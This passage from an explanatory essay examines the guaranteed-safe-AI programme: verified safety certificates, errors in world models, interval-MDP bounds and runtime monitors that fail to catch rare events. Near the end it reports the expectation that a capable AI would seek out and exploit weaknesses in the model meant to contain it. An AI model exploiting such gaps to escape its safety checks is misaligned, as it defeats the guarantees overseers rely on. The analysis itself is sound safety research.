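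Checking this certificate takes three multiplications and doesn't require trusting the program that found the scores. For a larger system, the score could be a neural network, and the checker would have to confirm the limit on how much it rises for whole regions of states at once. Dalrymple wants the checking program to be formally verified. Hartmanns and colleagues got wrong answers from supposedly sound algorithms, which is a good reason to verify it.

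Ammann takes the same approach in her thesis. She writes that physical systems with neural controllers have state spaces too large for techniques designed for hand-written programs, and she wants the toolkit to store certificates alongside the world models they certify. So the programme has accepted much of the commenter's point about existing tools.

The measurements so far don't show whether certificates will scale. PRoTECT quickly found a strong certificate for a single heated room, but its certificate for a system with three variables gave a much weaker bound. Better AI might find certificates that today's search programs miss, but some safe systems may have no certificate simple enough to check. In a comment under his list, Dalrymple put the chance that the whole plan would work in time at about 30%.

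### A correct answer about the wrong model

Even a perfect verifier proves results only about its model. If the real probability of a third line failure is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the daily bound of 0.2% becomes 1% and the system no longer meets the requirement, even though every step of the calculation was correct. The Orchard game with an uncertain die showed the same effect. For many of the proposed uses, no one has a model whose error is known. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a system that screens DNA orders, would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. *The Singapore Consensus* says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

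Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly, so a regulator can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the model down, but not to trust the number computed from it. They also argue that an AI system could cause a catastrophe only if it could plan reliably in the real world, which would show that accurate world models are possible. But that ability may be encoded in a neural network that no one can read, while a certificate needs a model that experts can audit.

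Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and one step per hour, this bound is 0.976 for a day and 0.0002 for a year. For the grid, model error at that rate would exceed the 1% that the operator allows per day.

A verifier can also prove the bound for every model in a set, as value iteration on an interval MDP does. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to security rules for AI agents. Suppose an agent leaks personal data only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 1% of cases. The probability of a leak is 0.01% if the misses are independent, but 1% if both detectors fail on the same inputs. The paper's method computes upper bounds that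 hold however the misses are correlated.

A larger set gives a weaker bound. If the model allows people to do anything, they can cause the blackout themselves, and the maximum probability is 1 whatever the AI system does. As a partial remedy, Ammann's thesis suggests bounding the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI system did nothing. A set also helps only if it contains a model close enough to reality, so it gives no protection against a type of failure that nobody thought to include.

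Dalrymple and colleagues recommend comparing the model with observations while the system runs, and switching to a trustworthy backup controller if they disagree. This works well for frequent events but poorly for rare ones. Suppose the true probability of a first line failure is 0.003 per hour, three times the model's limit, which would triple the daily bound to 0.6%. Over 1,000 hours of normal operation, the grid would have about three failures on average, while the model predicts at most one. A monitor that raises the alarm at five failures would have only a 0.4% chance of a false alarm if the model were correct, but only about an 18% chance of detecting this error. If an event happens once in a million hours, the monitor may not observe it at all before an accident.

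All three replies are weaker if the AI system searches for the model's mistakes. A policy chosen because it scores well in the model will tend to favour situations where the model is too optimistic, so an error rate measured under ordinary operation may not apply to it. In an online reply about incorrect models, Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, says he thinks a weak model is often enough against a typical human opponent, but he expects a powerful AI to look for weaknesses in the model and exploit them. The world model therefore has to be more accurate when the system it is meant to contain is more capable.
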